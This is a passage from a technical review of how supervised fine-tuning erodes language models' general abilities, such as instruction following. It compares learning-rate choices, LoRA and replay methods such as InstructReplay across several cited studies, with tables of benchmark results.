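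The recovery tests described here used models with at most 13 billion weights, and the cleanest ones measured knowledge of facts. A more decisive experiment would use a current open-weight chat model with hundreds of billions of weights and its version from before instruction tuning. Researchers would fine-tune the chat model on about 10,000 short answers, as Shi and colleagues did, and save copies throughout. They would then train every copy on the same small repair set, perhaps 200 replies that obey limits on length and letter case, and test each copy on other kinds of instruction, such as writing JSON or opening with a given phrase.

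The researchers would train the version from before instruction tuning on the same 200 replies. If the damaged chat model improved much faster, its instruction tuning must have partly survived. If the two improved at the same rate, the repair would probably be teaching the behavior from scratch. Repeating the test on copies saved later in training would show when recovery starts to become harder. The researchers could also remove the largest component of each weight change from some copies, remove a random component from others as a control, and score the copies' answers without retraining. They should give the same tests to unrepaired copies to show how the model would behave if someone deployed it as it was.

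## How much depends on the learning rate and on training fewer weights?

The learning rate in fine-tuning sets how far each update moves the weights. Researchers usually try a few rates and keep the one that scores best on the target task. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach argue that this practice caused much of the forgetting that earlier studies blamed on supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Two rates can teach a task about equally well, but one may damage the model's other abilities far more.

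### Nine points of retention for one point of gain

Joshi and colleagues repeated the tool-use experiment that Shenfeld's group had used to compare SFT with self-distillation. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an instruction-tuned model, for two passes over 4,046 examples of choosing a software tool and filling in its inputs. The table shows average results over three runs for each of two SFT settings. The higher learning rate was 5 × 10⁻⁵, with 64 examples per update, and the lower was 1 × 10⁻⁵, with 16.

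| Test | Before | Higher rate | Lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use (target task) | 41.2% | 67.4% | 66.3% |
| IFEval | 73.3% | 40.1% | 69.9% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 64.0% | 47.4% | 61.2% |
| TruthfulQA | 47.9% | 36.1% | 45.7% |
| MMLU | 71.8% | 70.5% | 71.6% |
| Average of six general tests | 65.0% | 54.3% | 63.5% |

Before rounding, the lower learning rate gives scores 1.03 points lower on tool use and 9.27 points higher on the general tests. The tool-use test has 97 questions, so a 1.03-point difference is one question on average. Someone who chose the rate by tool-use score alone would take the higher one and then report that SFT had lowered the model's IFEval score by 33 points.

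The run with the lower learning rate used smaller batches, so it made about 500 updates instead of 125. The learning rate multiplied by the number of updates was therefore similar in both runs, at roughly 0.005 in one and 0.006 in the other. In the small models that Luo, Lee and colleagues studied, this product determined how quickly an old writing habit disappeared. If the same were true here, both runs should have lowered IFEval scores by similar amounts. They didn't, so a few large steps seem to do harm that many small ones avoid.

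Joshi and colleagues also revisited Chen's comparison of SFT with reinforcement learning. With the learning rate from Chen's released code, SFT on MMLU questions raised Llama-3.1-8B's score by 9.3 points and lowered its average on other tests by 33.0. With a lower rate and smaller batches, SFT gained 12.1 points and lost nothing on average, while reinforcement learning gained 12.0 and lost 1.2. In the 1-billion-weight Llama, reinforcement learning still did better, gaining 8.7 points and losing 0.1, while SFT with the gentler settings gained 6.2 and lost 2.7. But the reinforcement learning runs used settings taken from the earlier work, so only SFT benefited from tuning this time.

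### A selection rule that counts losses

For their main comparison, Joshi and colleagues used three target tasks: tool use, chemistry questions (2,674 examples) and questions from the US bar exam (1,501 examples with explanations). For SFT they tried seven learning rates with three batch sizes each. They measured retention as the average over nine categories: programming, instruction following, factuality, general knowledge, commonsense, working out what a pronoun refers to, mathematics, resistance to jailbreaks, and refusal of harmful prompts. If a is accuracy on the target task, r is the retention average, and a₀ and r₀ are their values before training, the rule picks the settings with the highest

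U = (a − a₀) + (r − r₀)

They calculated U on validation questions and reported results on others, except for tool use, where the 97 questions had to serve both purposes.

On chemistry, choosing by target score alone would have raised SFT's gain by another 2.2 points and lowered its retention by another 7.1 points. The table shows results under the joint rule for SFT and self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), in percentage points.

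| Model and task | Gain, SFT | Gain, SDFT | Average drop, SFT | Average drop, SDFT | IFEval drop, SFT | IFEval drop, SDFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, chemistry | 34.6 | 37.0 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 9.0 | 15.6 |
| 7B, tool use | 28.5 | 28.5 | 2.8 | 2.1 | 7.4 | 12.7 |
| 7B, bar exam | 23.3 | 26.7 | 9.9 | 5.4 | 22.9 | 23.3 |
| 14B, chemistry | 26.5 | 29.8 | 1.3 | 3.1 | 4.4 | 13.6 |
| 14B, tool use | 7.6 | 6.9 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
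| 14B, bar exam | 19.9 | 24.6 | 5.3 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 6.7 |

SFT is competitive with SDFT on chemistry and tool use at both model sizes, but SDFT is clearly better on the bar exam, where it learned more and forgot less. If the 7-billion-weight model may lose at most 3 points of retention, SFT can gain only 7.3 points on the bar exam, while SDFT can gain 18.5. SDFT also tolerated a wider range of learning rates before it did serious damage. Training on the model's own text therefore still seems to help when learning and retention conflict, but retention doesn't always require it. The larger model also forgot severely under badly chosen settings, so its settings still need tuning.

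The retention average, U, hides much of the loss in instruction following because IFEval is only one of its nine categories. A 9-point drop on IFEval by itself lowers U by only one point. After SFT on chemistry, the average fell by 1.4 points and IFEval by 9.0. SDFT did no better than SFT on IFEval in any row, which is surprising given how well it preserved IFEval in Shenfeld's experiments. The selection rule probably explains much of this. In the 7-billion-weight model, a gentler SDFT run scored 67.4% on tool use and 69.1% on IFEval, while the run that the rule selected scored 69.8% and 60.6%. The selected run got only two or three more tool-use questions right and scored 8.5 points lower on IFEval, so someone who cared about instruction following would surely prefer the gentler run.

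Joshi and colleagues looked for a measure that could replace testing a model's old abilities, but neither the distance the weights had moved nor the loss on the new task distinguished settings that harmed those abilities from settings that didn't. Fewer tests can be enough, though. Choosing settings by three categories (MMLU, mathematics and refusal of harmful prompts) led to the same choices as using all nine. Tests that require a written answer are worth checking first, because at the highest learning rate their scores fell by 20 to 49 points, compared with 3 to 8 points for the other tests.

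### How small is small enough?

In *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models of about 3 to 4 billion weights on 10,100 medical calculations with worked reasoning, and on 49,000 labels for how well a product matches a search. At a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶, the models usually learned the task about as well as at higher rates and kept much more of their average score on IFEval, school mathematics and programming. They point out that many reports of severe forgetting came from training at 5 × 10⁻⁶ or 2 × 10⁻⁵.

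Their theoretical argument puts a limit on the damage. If training has to lower the loss on the new task by Δ, then under their assumptions

rise in old loss ≤ k₁Δ + k₂Δ²λ

where λ is the size of each step and k₁ and k₂ depend on the model and the data. Smaller steps shrink the second term but leave the first alone, so the formula allows for some forgetting at any rate. This matches Lin and colleagues' own finding that small rates didn't always prevent it. But an upper limit only says how bad things could get, and real losses may be far below it.

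They also show that the largest safe step is proportional to 1/√s, where s is the number of tokens per example that the model gives a low probability. Worked reasoning contains more of these tokens than a label alone. In their product task, training on labels alone did about as well at 5 × 10⁻⁶ as at 1 × 10⁻⁶, while training with reasoning needed the lower rate.

Shi and colleagues' results are hard to reconcile with this argument, which implies that short answers should be relatively safe. Their biomedical and engineering answers averaged about 30 tokens, and they trained for 300 updates at a constant learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵, the same as the peak rate in the gentler tool-use run. The tool-use rate declined over time, so its sum over all updates was about 0.0025, compared with 0.003 for Shi and colleagues. Yet the tool-use model lost 3 points on IFEval, while Shi and colleagues' models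 lost 45 on average.

The learning rate can't explain this difference. The models and the scoring also differ. Joshi and colleagues count individual instructions under the looser IFEval score, while Shi and colleagues require a reply to obey every instruction in the prompt. I would not expect scoring to account for 40 points, but the difference in training data might. A model that learns to answer in one short sentence has to change its way of responding more than one that learns to call tools, which is what the first view predicts.

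### A lower rate that did more harm

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, report a result in the opposite direction, with the lower learning rate doing more than twice as much damage. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics problems with long written-out reasoning. After one pass through the data, the model's IFEval score fell from 64.2% to 54.3% with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, and to 40.5% with 1 × 10⁻⁵.

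The length of training is probably the main reason. One pass was only 80 updates. When Ren and colleagues continued at the higher rate for eight passes, the IFEval score recovered to 68.9%, above its starting value. Scores on other tests also fell and recovered, and they tended to be lowest when the model's answers were longest. Early in training, the model had apparently learned to reason at length but not yet when to stop. After 80 updates at a fifth of the rate, it may have been at an earlier and worse stage of the same process. In the tool-use comparison, by contrast, the run with the lower rate had four times as many updates and nearly matched the other run's target score.

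The data also mattered, even with the same schedule and learning rate. The model scored 71.7% on IFEval when the reasoning was removed from its training data, leaving only short step-by-step solutions. It scored 52.8% when trained on NuminaMath, a set of lower-quality solutions.

The effect of the starting model is the hardest of the three to assess. Qwen3-14B-Base had no separate instruction tuning, so these runs partly measure how a model acquires assistant behavior, while the others measure how a model loses it. InternLM2.5-20B, also a base model, did not recover, going from 51.1% to 46.9% over the same eight passes. Training an instruction-tuned model on the same reasoning traces, at both learning rates and until the target scores match, would show how much the starting model matters.

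High learning rates are still risky. When Ren and colleagues doubled the rate to 1 × 10⁻⁴, kept it constant and trained for 16 passes, scores fell across most tests, including mathematics.

### A learning rate that follows the loss

Most training schedules raise the rate briefly at the start and then lower it. The model therefore takes its largest steps early, when its loss on the new task is highest. Prashant and colleagues argue that this is the wrong way round. They prove, for plain gradient descent, that one step raises the loss on old tasks by at most

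C₁ η √L + C₂ η² L

where η is the learning rate, L is the loss on the current batch, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. The proof has three parts:

1. The change in the log probability of any old answer is at most a constant times the distance the weights move, plus a smaller term in the square of that distance.
2. The weights move by η times the gradient, and the gradient is at most a constant times the gap between the model's probabilities and those of the training data.
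3. By a standard result called Pinsker's inequality, that gap is at most √(2 · KL), and the KL divergence is never larger than the loss.

To hold the main term steady, the rate should fall as the loss rises. Their method, FINCH, sets

η = min(η_base / √L, η_max)

with L averaged over recent batches. At a loss of 4, the rate is half what it would be at a loss of 1. At a loss of 0.25 it is double, unless it reaches the cap of 5 × 10⁻⁵.

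Besides the invented authors, Prashant and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3-8B on chemistry questions and on instruction following in Galician. FINCH matched or slightly beat ordinary SFT on the target task in nearly every case. It also caused less forgetting, measured as the average change on four general tests. Added up over the six fine-tuned models, the loss was 61.9 points with ordinary SFT and 3.9 with FINCH. Llama-3-8B's IFEval score did not change when it was trained on the invented authors with FINCH.

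They picked the ordinary runs by target score alone, the practice Joshi and colleagues object to, but they also tried a fixed low learning rate, the highest that kept average forgetting below 2 points on validation data. At that rate, Qwen3-4B scored 65.8% on the questions about invented authors, compared with 83.3% for FINCH, and 56.7% on chemistry, compared with 65.0%. These comparisons are more convincing because both methods caused little forgetting.

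These results are also evidence against the claim that a small learning rate is enough. The model can't work out an invented author's birthplace from anything it already knows, so storing it may take larger weight updates or many more small ones. Prashant and colleagues stopped at five passes and tried no fixed rate below 5 × 10⁻⁶, so they didn't test whether longer training would have closed the gap.

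The theory supports FINCH less firmly than the results do, because the proof covers plain gradient descent while the experiments used a version of Adam. Any learning-rate schedule that starts low and rises might also work as well, whether or not it follows the loss. Limiting the size of gradients directly worked less well than FINCH, though the same argument might seem to support it. In Llama-3-8B, a tight limit cut average forgetting on the invented authors from 9.0 points to 3.6 but lowered the target score from 83.3% to 78.0%. In Qwen3-4B, a limit that halved the forgetting also prevented most of the learning.

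### Training fewer weights

LoRA's reputation for protecting old abilities goes back to Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), who trained Llama-2-7B on code and mathematics in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. They measured forgetting by average accuracy on three multiple-choice tests of commonsense and science. After instruction-style training on code, a fully trained model scored 41.4% and a LoRA model of rank 64 scored 50.9%. After training on mathematics, the scores were nearly equal, at 55.9% for full training and 56.7% for LoRA at rank 256. The LoRA models also learned less, and a method that changes a model less will usually both learn and forget less.

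LoRA doesn't always learn less than full training. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) reviews studies showing that it can match full training on classification, instruction tuning and chat, but it has trailed on harder tasks such as writing code and long texts. The narrow sets in this field mostly resemble the easier tasks, so it is more useful to measure how much general instruction following a model loses when LoRA learns the narrow task as well as full training does.

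Shi and colleagues' experiment doesn't answer it. Averaged over their six combinations of model and subject, the results in percentage points were:

| Method | Gain on new facts | Average drop on five general tests | Drop per point gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full training | 15.2 | 28.1 | 1.8 |
| LoRA | 5.1 | 13.7 | 2.7 |

LoRA lost half as much as full fine-tuning but learned only a third as much, so it lost more for each point it learned. But it preserved answer formats better. On BIG-Bench Hard, the scoring program couldn't parse 189 of the LoRA models' 1,620 answers, compared with 721 after full fine-tuning and 96 before fine-tuning.

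The loss in instruction following per point gained on the task is not a fair measure either. If a model learns the form of the answers before their content, as the first view holds, then any half-trained model will already have most of the loss but little of the gain. Full fine-tuning might look just as bad if it were stopped at a gain of 5.1 points. Shi and colleagues also fixed LoRA's settings in advance, at rank 16 and a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁴ for the same 300 updates, and they leave tuning each method to future work. A LoRA run that gained only 5 points may have needed more updates or a different learning rate.

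Prashant and colleagues did tune LoRA, again for target score alone. Their results come closer to a comparison at equal gain.

| Model and task | Target score, full | Target score, LoRA | IFEval change, full | IFEval change, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, invented authors | 83.5 | 82.3 | −9.4 | −9.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, invented authors | 83.3 | 82.0 | −21.7 | −15.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, chemistry | 62.5 | 51.7 | −17.6 | −2.1 |
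| Llama-3-8B, chemistry | 55.8 | 53.3 | −23.3 | −2.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, Galician | 89.0 | 90.5 | −25.1 | −45.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, Galician | 97.0 | 97.0 | −16.7 | −16.7 |

LoRA preserved IFEval scores well on chemistry, though Qwen3-4B also learned much less chemistry with it. In the other four rows, where the target scores nearly match, LoRA helped somewhat once, made little or no difference twice and did far worse once. The last row, Llama-3-8B on Galician, deserves little weight because every IFEval change reported for it, across all methods, is a multiple of about 4.2 points, which suggests a test of only 24 prompts. The lowest learning rate tried for LoRA was 2 × 10⁻⁴, twice the rate that Shi and colleagues used, so LoRA runs at lower rates might have preserved more of the IFEval score.

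### How a small update can do large damage

LoRA's rank limits how many directions the update to a weight matrix can use, but not how large the update can be in any of them. A habit of stopping after one sentence might need far fewer than the 16 directions that a rank of 16 allows. In principle, one could be enough, if the update responded to a feature present in every answer by raising the probability of the token that ends the reply.

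Shuttleworth and colleagues found that LoRA tends to concentrate its changes. They split each weight matrix into components ordered by size, before and after fine-tuning, and compared the components' directions. After full fine-tuning, the ten largest components almost always pointed the same way as components of the original matrix. After LoRA training, some of the largest components, which they call "intruder dimensions", were nearly perpendicular to every original one.

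Intruder dimensions cause some of the forgetting. When Shuttleworth and colleagues scaled them down after training, the models got much better again at predicting pretraining text and lost little accuracy on the new task. Scaling down other components didn't have this effect. Palit and colleagues similarly restored old facts by removing the largest component of the weight change.

In most of their runs, LoRA still forgot less. They trained RoBERTa, a small language model, to the same accuracy with both methods on six classification tasks, and full training damaged its language modeling more every time. This is a fairer test than Biderman and colleagues', because the LoRA models had learned as much as the fully trained ones. However, the result depended on the learning rate and on α, a number that multiplies LoRA's update. Different settings gave nearly the same accuracy on the new task but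 very different amounts of forgetting, and with some settings LoRA forgot more than full training did. When LoRA models learned several tasks in a row, they also accumulated intruder dimensions and tended to forget more of the earlier tasks.

*Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (Pandey, 2026) seems to contradict this. Pandey trained BERT, another small model, on four language tasks in a row. Accuracy on earlier tasks fell by an average of 19.9 points with full training and 0.6 with LoRA. But both methods used the same learning rate, 2 × 10⁻⁵, which is low for LoRA, and the LoRA models finished with lower average accuracy (59.5% against 64.5%). They may have forgotten less because they had learned less. Pandey also found that forgetting dropped sharply once more than about 95% of the weights were frozen, with or without LoRA,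 so the low-rank form of the update may not be what reduces forgetting. Neither Pandey nor Shuttleworth and colleagues tested how well the models still followed instructions.

### Comparing methods at equal gain

To compare LoRA with full training fairly, researchers need to tune both methods and compare them at the same score on the target task. Lin and colleagues did neither. They ran LoRA at 1 × 10⁻⁶, the learning rate that suited full training, and it averaged 18% on the medical calculations, compared with 53% for full training. The LoRA models also did worse on the general tests, mainly because one of them, Gemma3-4B, scored only 12%, which looks more like a failed run than a property of LoRA.

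Even a wide sweep of learning rates can miss the range where a method works. Zhu and colleagues wanted to rule out poor tuning as the reason for SDFT's weak results, so they tried up to six learning rates for it, from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 3 × 10⁻⁴, and compared the results with a single run of their own method. Only the two lowest of those rates fall between 1 × 10⁻⁵ and 5 × 10⁻⁵, the range that contains all the SDFT settings Joshi and colleagues selected. The best rates may differ between the two studies, though, because they used different models.

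Researchers can compare methods better with whole curves than with single runs. They could save copies of a model throughout training, at several learning rates, and plot each copy's IFEval score against its target score. One method beats another if its curve is higher at the same target score. If the curves cross, the choice depends on the target score needed. They would need copies from late in training as well as early, or the dip that Ren and colleagues found could be mistaken for permanent damage.

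For Shi and colleagues' biomedical answers, this would mean comparing IFEval scores between models that had learned the same number of facts, whether by full training or by LoRA. Their runs show how much damage one ordinary recipe can do, but not how much of that damage is unavoidable when a model learns those facts.

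## Which examples must be rehearsed to keep general behavior?

Models can learn those biomedical facts with much less damage if they also rehearse general requests throughout training. When Shi and colleagues added this rehearsal to the same questions and answers, the models learned about as much across the six combinations of model and subject (a gain of 15.5 points, compared with 15.2 without rehearsal). The average drop on the five general tests shrank from 28.1 points to 2.4. When asked for the voting letter, SmolLM3 trained with rehearsal wrote 195 words, all in lowercase.

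Researchers call this kind of rehearsal replay. Shi and colleagues also varied what the models rehearsed while leaving the rest of the training alone, which makes the experiment a test of the competing explanations of forgetting:

- If a model applies the form of its training answers to every request, it should rehearse replies to general requests, because that is where the form does harm.
- If new training overwrites what the weights stored, any text that draws on the stored abilities should help, even text that looks nothing like a chat.
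- If the damage comes from text the model would not have written, it should matter who wrote the rehearsed answers. Keeping the model close to its initial version on the new task should help too, since Shenfeld and colleagues found that distance on the new task predicts forgetting.
- If the model infers a character from its training answers, ordinary helpful replies should protect it regardless of who wrote them.

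### The InstructReplay objective

Shi and colleagues call their method InstructReplay. Before training, the initial model answers 9,600 general prompts once. They cover instruction following, academic questions, mathematics, programming and translation in equal numbers. Answers stop at 512 tokens, and the researchers keep all of them, right or wrong. Training then minimizes

L_task + λ · L_replay, with λ = 0.25

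L_task is the usual SFT loss on the biomedical or engineering answers. L_replay uses the saved answers. For a general prompt r with a saved answer z of n tokens, it is

(1/n) Σ KL(p₀(· | r, z₁ … zₜ₋₁) ‖ p(· | r, z₁ … zₜ₋₁))

averaged over all the saved answers. At each point in a saved answer, the initial model p₀ and the model in training p both read the prompt and the answer so far, then give probabilities for every possible next token. Each update uses 32 task answers and 32 saved ones.

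The penalty changes the score of a token v in proportion to p(v) − p₀(v), the difference between its current probability and its probability under the initial model. Suppose the initial model would end its reply after the first sentence of a letter 2% of the time, and biomedical training has raised this to 60%. The difference is 0.58, so the penalty lowers the score of the token that ends the reply, and stops once the probability is back at 2%. The penalty applies only at points in the saved answers, so it protects other letters only through the shared weights.

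For small weight changes, the penalty acts like the curvature term in the overwriting view, measured on the rehearsed text, so the choice of text determines which changes the penalty discourages. Replay compares the outputs directly, so unlike elastic weight consolidation, it doesn't need an estimate of how much each weight matters.

### Five kinds of rehearsal

The table shows the average change on four of the tests, the average drop over all five, and the gain on the new facts, in percentage points. All versions with rehearsal used the same λ and the same number of updates.

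| What the models rehearsed | IFEval | BIG-Bench Hard | HumanEval+ | MMLU | Average drop | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −44.9 | −36.0 | −30.5 | −0.4 | 28.1 | 15.2 |
| The new task's answers | −43.3 | −23.7 | −21.4 | +0.1 | 20.6 | 14.0 |
| Free text without the chat format | −14.2 | −6.2 | −15.9 | −0.8 | 9.2 | 15.6 |
| A dataset's answers to general prompts | −7.4 | −6.7 | −10.9 | −5.3 | 7.5 | 15.7 |
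| The model's own answers, as fixed tokens | −4.0 | +0.8 | −5.7 | −0.9 | 3.1 | 15.0 |
| The model's own answers, with full probabilities | −2.6 | −0.7 | −1.0 | −1.3 | 2.4 | 15.5 |

Applying the penalty to the new task's answers barely helped instruction following, although it did help mathematics and reasoning. A weak penalty for moving away from the initial model on the new task is therefore not enough to keep general behavior. This isn't a clean test of the link between distance and forgetting, because the task loss and the penalty conflict on the same tokens. The penalty had only a quarter of the task loss's weight, so it may not have kept the models very close to the initial one. It also covered only about a tenth as many token positions as the penalties in the other versions.

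The comparison between free text and the model's own answers is cleaner. Shi and colleagues generated the free text by giving the initial model only the marker that begins a document. They then trimmed each sample to the length of the matching saved answer, so the penalty and the number of tokens were identical. Free text removed about two thirds of the drop in IFEval score even though it contained no chat turns. The overwriting view predicts some such protection. If the damage came only from a habit tied to the chat format, free text should have helped much less.

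The remaining loss fits the first view better. On instructions to begin or end a reply with a given phrase, the pass rate fell from 90% before fine-tuning to 13% after plain fine-tuning. It was 55% with rehearsal of free text and 89% with rehearsal of the model's own answers. For formats such as lists and sections, which also occur in ordinary documents, the pass rate was 90% before fine-tuning and 83% with free-text rehearsal. Models seem to need rehearsal on actual replies to keep following instructions about how a reply starts and ends. However, the test has only 13 such instructions, so a larger one is needed to confirm the pattern.

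### Who wrote the rehearsed answers

The general prompts came from a public dataset that includes answers. Replaying those answers led to an average drop of 7.5 points, compared with 3.1 points when replaying the models' own answers to the same prompts with the same loss function. The general prompts alone therefore don't explain the benefit.

The gradient may explain these results. Training on tokens saved from the initial model changes the score of a token v, on average, in proportion to p₀(v) − p(v), the same correction that training on the full probabilities gives. The two methods differ only in how noisy the correction is, and their results are close. In both, the average correction is zero at the start of training, when p equals p₀. With another author's answers it isn't zero, so the model moves toward that author's style before it has forgotten anything.

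The size of the effect varies a lot. Most of the damage to MMLU occurred in SmolLM3, which lost 18 points in one run and 12 in the other. For Qwen3-4B trained on biomedicine, the dataset's answers did slightly less damage than the model's own answers (1.8 points compared with 2.1). Shi and colleagues also found that 986 of the dataset's 1,920 academic answers were flawed because they began with an empty reasoning block. When they removed these blocks and retrained SmolLM3, MMLU didn't recover and the average drop grew from about 11 points to 15. The cause of the MMLU loss is still unknown.

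Models that rehearsed the dataset's answers wrote mathematics solutions of the original length but still lost 4.3 points on MATH-500, which also suggests that brevity doesn't fully explain the loss.

The model can also supply the new task's answers. In another comparison by Shi and colleagues, the initial model rewrote each biomedical or engineering answer in its own words before training. This cut the average drop in general performance from 28.1 points to 11.5 without any general prompts, but the gain on the new task fell to 12.7. Self-distillation fine-tuning had a drop of 14.2 and a gain of 8.5. Rewriting thus prevented more than half of the damage and self-distillation about half, while rehearsing general replies prevented over 90%.

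These results provide little evidence for or against the character view, because all the rehearsed answers came from ordinary assistants and nothing in the biomedical answers suggested a bad assistant.

### How far the comparison can be trusted

Rehearsing the model's own answers convincingly beats plain fine-tuning, but its advantage over other kinds of rehearsal is less certain. Shi and colleagues scored each method by its gain minus its average drop and calculated how much the differences between methods could vary with the choice of test questions. The model's own answers, with full probabilities, were reliably better than free text in four of the six settings, than the dataset's answers in two, and than the version with fixed tokens in none. They repeated the main method's training three times with similar results, but report only one run per setting for each alternative kind of rehearsal.

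All three models have 3 to 4 billion weights, and training lasted only 300 updates. The tests also resemble the rehearsed prompts, which include instruction following, mathematics and programming. It isn't known whether this mixture protects abilities it leaves out, such as handling very long documents. Shi and colleagues didn't test refusals or any other safety behavior.

A stronger penalty doesn't necessarily remove the remaining loss. With λ at 4 instead of 0.25, Qwen3-4B's average drop after the engineering training shrank from 1.4 points to 1.2, but the model learned a quarter less. SmolLM3's drop grew from 4.7 points to 5.1.

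### Self-generated replay from an empty prompt

The free text in this comparison follows self-generated replay, a method from Marek and colleagues, who reported much better results with it. The method uses free text, again with a KL penalty, as a substitute for the original pretraining data, which developers rarely publish.

A small experiment shows why rehearsing a model's own samples can work. Marek and colleagues trained a model with 2 million weights on four tasks in a row: adding numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits, and adding with remainders. With ordinary training, the model completely lost the ability to do each earlier task. It lost none of these abilities when it rehearsed samples it had generated before starting each new task. Those samples looked exactly like the old training data, so rehearsing them amounted to more training on the old tasks.

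A chat model's free text looks like its pretraining data instead. Samples from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct began with the title of a clinical trial, the history of Cinderella or the first lines of a Python program. Marek and colleagues fine-tuned this model on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, and found that the penalty almost eliminated forgetting. But they measured forgetting on MMLU, CommonsenseQA and ARC-Challenge, which test knowledge and reasoning about facts. Free text may well be enough to preserve those abilities, but the IFEval losses in Shi and colleagues' runs suggest that it isn't enough to preserve instruction following.

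Marek and colleagues trained the chat model for up to five passes, with one rehearsed sequence for every four task sequences and penalty weights between 1 and 10. Shi and colleagues also changed all of these settings to match their own method, so they tested the choice of rehearsed text rather than the original training procedure.

Marek and colleagues also tried replacing the model's free text with pretraining data from another model, OLMo 3. With the KL penalty, this worked as well as the model's own text. With ordinary next-token training on the same data, the model forgot more than it did with no rehearsal. The source of the rehearsed text therefore matters much less when the penalty compares full probabilities, because the model isn't trained to imitate the text. Shi and colleagues tested the dataset's answers only with ordinary next-token training. Replaying those answers with the KL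 penalty would show whether their source does any harm when the model is trained only to keep its old predictions.

### How much general data has been enough

The smallest successful share comes from *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*. In base models with 41 million to 1.27 billion weights, making 1% of the training data pretraining text was enough to prevent most of the forgetting. The study fitted the pretraining loss after fine-tuning with

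initial loss + A · Dᵝ / ((1 + Bp) · N)ᵅ + E

Here D is the number of fine-tuning tokens, N the number of weights and p the share of pretraining text. The other letters are constants that depend on the subject. In this formula, replay has the same effect on forgetting as a larger model. For a collection of company emails, B is 1,560 and α is 0.46, so a 1% share of pretraining text has the same effect as making the model 16.6 times as large, and divides the main forgetting term by about 3.6. For court opinions, the same share divides that term by 2.7.

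A 1% rehearsal share would be risky for a small chat model's narrow fine-tuning. The study measured loss on web text, not instruction following. Its runs could also last 12,000 updates, so 1% of a full run came to between 3,840 and 15,360 sequences, whereas 1% of Shi and colleagues' runs would be about 97 general answers.

Other studies used much more general data, but they didn't look for the minimum needed. In *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ding and Wang (2025) trained Llama-3-70B-Instruct on a mixture of 17% medical and 83% general data. To get the general prompts, they gave the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and it wrote a plausible request. Marek and colleagues had avoided this approach because they doubted that chat models could write user prompts reliably.

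The IFEval score rose from 81.0% to 81.9%. It stayed between 80.4% and 82.7% when Ding and Wang used eight public datasets instead, although the score on difficult mathematics fell from 23.3% to as low as 15.4%. Adding filtered answers from two other models gave a slightly higher average over four tests than using filtered answers from Llama alone (39.2% compared with 39.1%), which is mild evidence against the idea that a model's own answers are always best. But every run included 83% general data and used a very low learning rate, so we can't tell from this study how much general data was necessary or how low the learning rate had to be.

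Rehearsal can also help with the new task. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that replaying some general text helped as much as having 1.87 times as much instruction data, 1.49 times as much mathematics or 1.09 times as much code. *Entropic Control for Homeostatic Optimization* (2026) compared ratios of new to old data from 0.25 to 4. Accuracy on mathematics, the new task, was highest at a ratio of 2 and fell when old data became scarcer. *Domain Adaptation of Foundation LLMs for e-Commerce* (2025) settled on equal parts new and old data for training on billions of tokens about online shopping, but that is closer to a second round of pretraining than to narrow fine-tuning.

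None of these studies reports how retention changes with the share of general data when a chat model learns from a few thousand narrow examples. Shi and colleagues tuned the ratio of general to narrow examples but report results only for equal numbers of each. Rerunning their experiment with 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 general answers would measure this and require few resources.

### A half share that is 8% of the tokens

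A mixture's proportions also depend on what we count. Suppose a training set has equal numbers of task answers with 30 tokens each and general answers with 340. The task supplies half the examples but only

30 / (30 + 340) = 8.1%

of the answer tokens. In Shi and colleagues' actual data, the figure was between 6% and 11%.

The balance between task and rehearsal depends on how the trainer averages the loss. In a batch with equal numbers of task and general answers, where the task answers contain 8% of the tokens, counting every token equally gives the task 8% of the weight and the general answers 92%. If the trainer averages within each answer first and then across answers, they get half each. Both methods are common, and switching between them changes the ratio of task to rehearsal weight by a factor of about 11, even if the data stays the same.

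Shi and colleagues average within each answer and multiply the replay loss by 0.25, which gives the task 80% of the total weight. Each task token then counts about 45 times as much as each general token:

(1/30) / (0.25/340) ≈ 45

If λ stayed the same but every token had equal weight, the task's share would be 30/(30 + 0.25 · 340), or 26%. Restoring the original balance would require a λ of about 0.022. A model trained with the wrong λ could learn too few facts or forget too much, and the cause would be hard to find because the data would be identical.

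These weights don't measure influence on the model, because the KL penalty starts at zero and grows only as the model changes, while the task loss is high from the beginning. But they show why a description like "half of the data was general" isn't enough to reproduce a result.

### Letting the initial model write the final answer

Replay requires a new training run, which is no help to someone who has only the finished model. Tang and colleagues propose a remedy called SFT-as-context, which needs no training and uses both versions of the model:

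1. The fine-tuned model answers the request.
2. The initial model reads the request and this answer, with instructions to keep the answer unless it contains a definite error or breaks a requirement. It then writes the final reply.

The recovery rate measures how much of the difference between the two models the method recovered. It is (s − a)/(b − a), where s is the method's score on a test and a and b are the scores of the worse and better model. On average, the method kept 92.0% of the gains from fine-tuning and recovered 94.2% of the general abilities lost. The coding models' IFEval scores, which had fallen from 75.0% to 45.1%, returned to 74.8%. The nutrition models again recognized 98.0% of inputs unrelated to food, compared with 22.6% after fine-tuning. Their average error on English meals rose slightly, from 16.4 to 18.4, but was still far below the initial models' 35.3.

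The initial model does more than choose between two answers. On MathIF, SFT-as-context got both the mathematics and the rules right 30.7% of the time, while always picking the better of the two models' answers would have done so 27.2% of the time. In the polynomial example, the initial model copied the correct remainder and rewrote the solution in lowercase.

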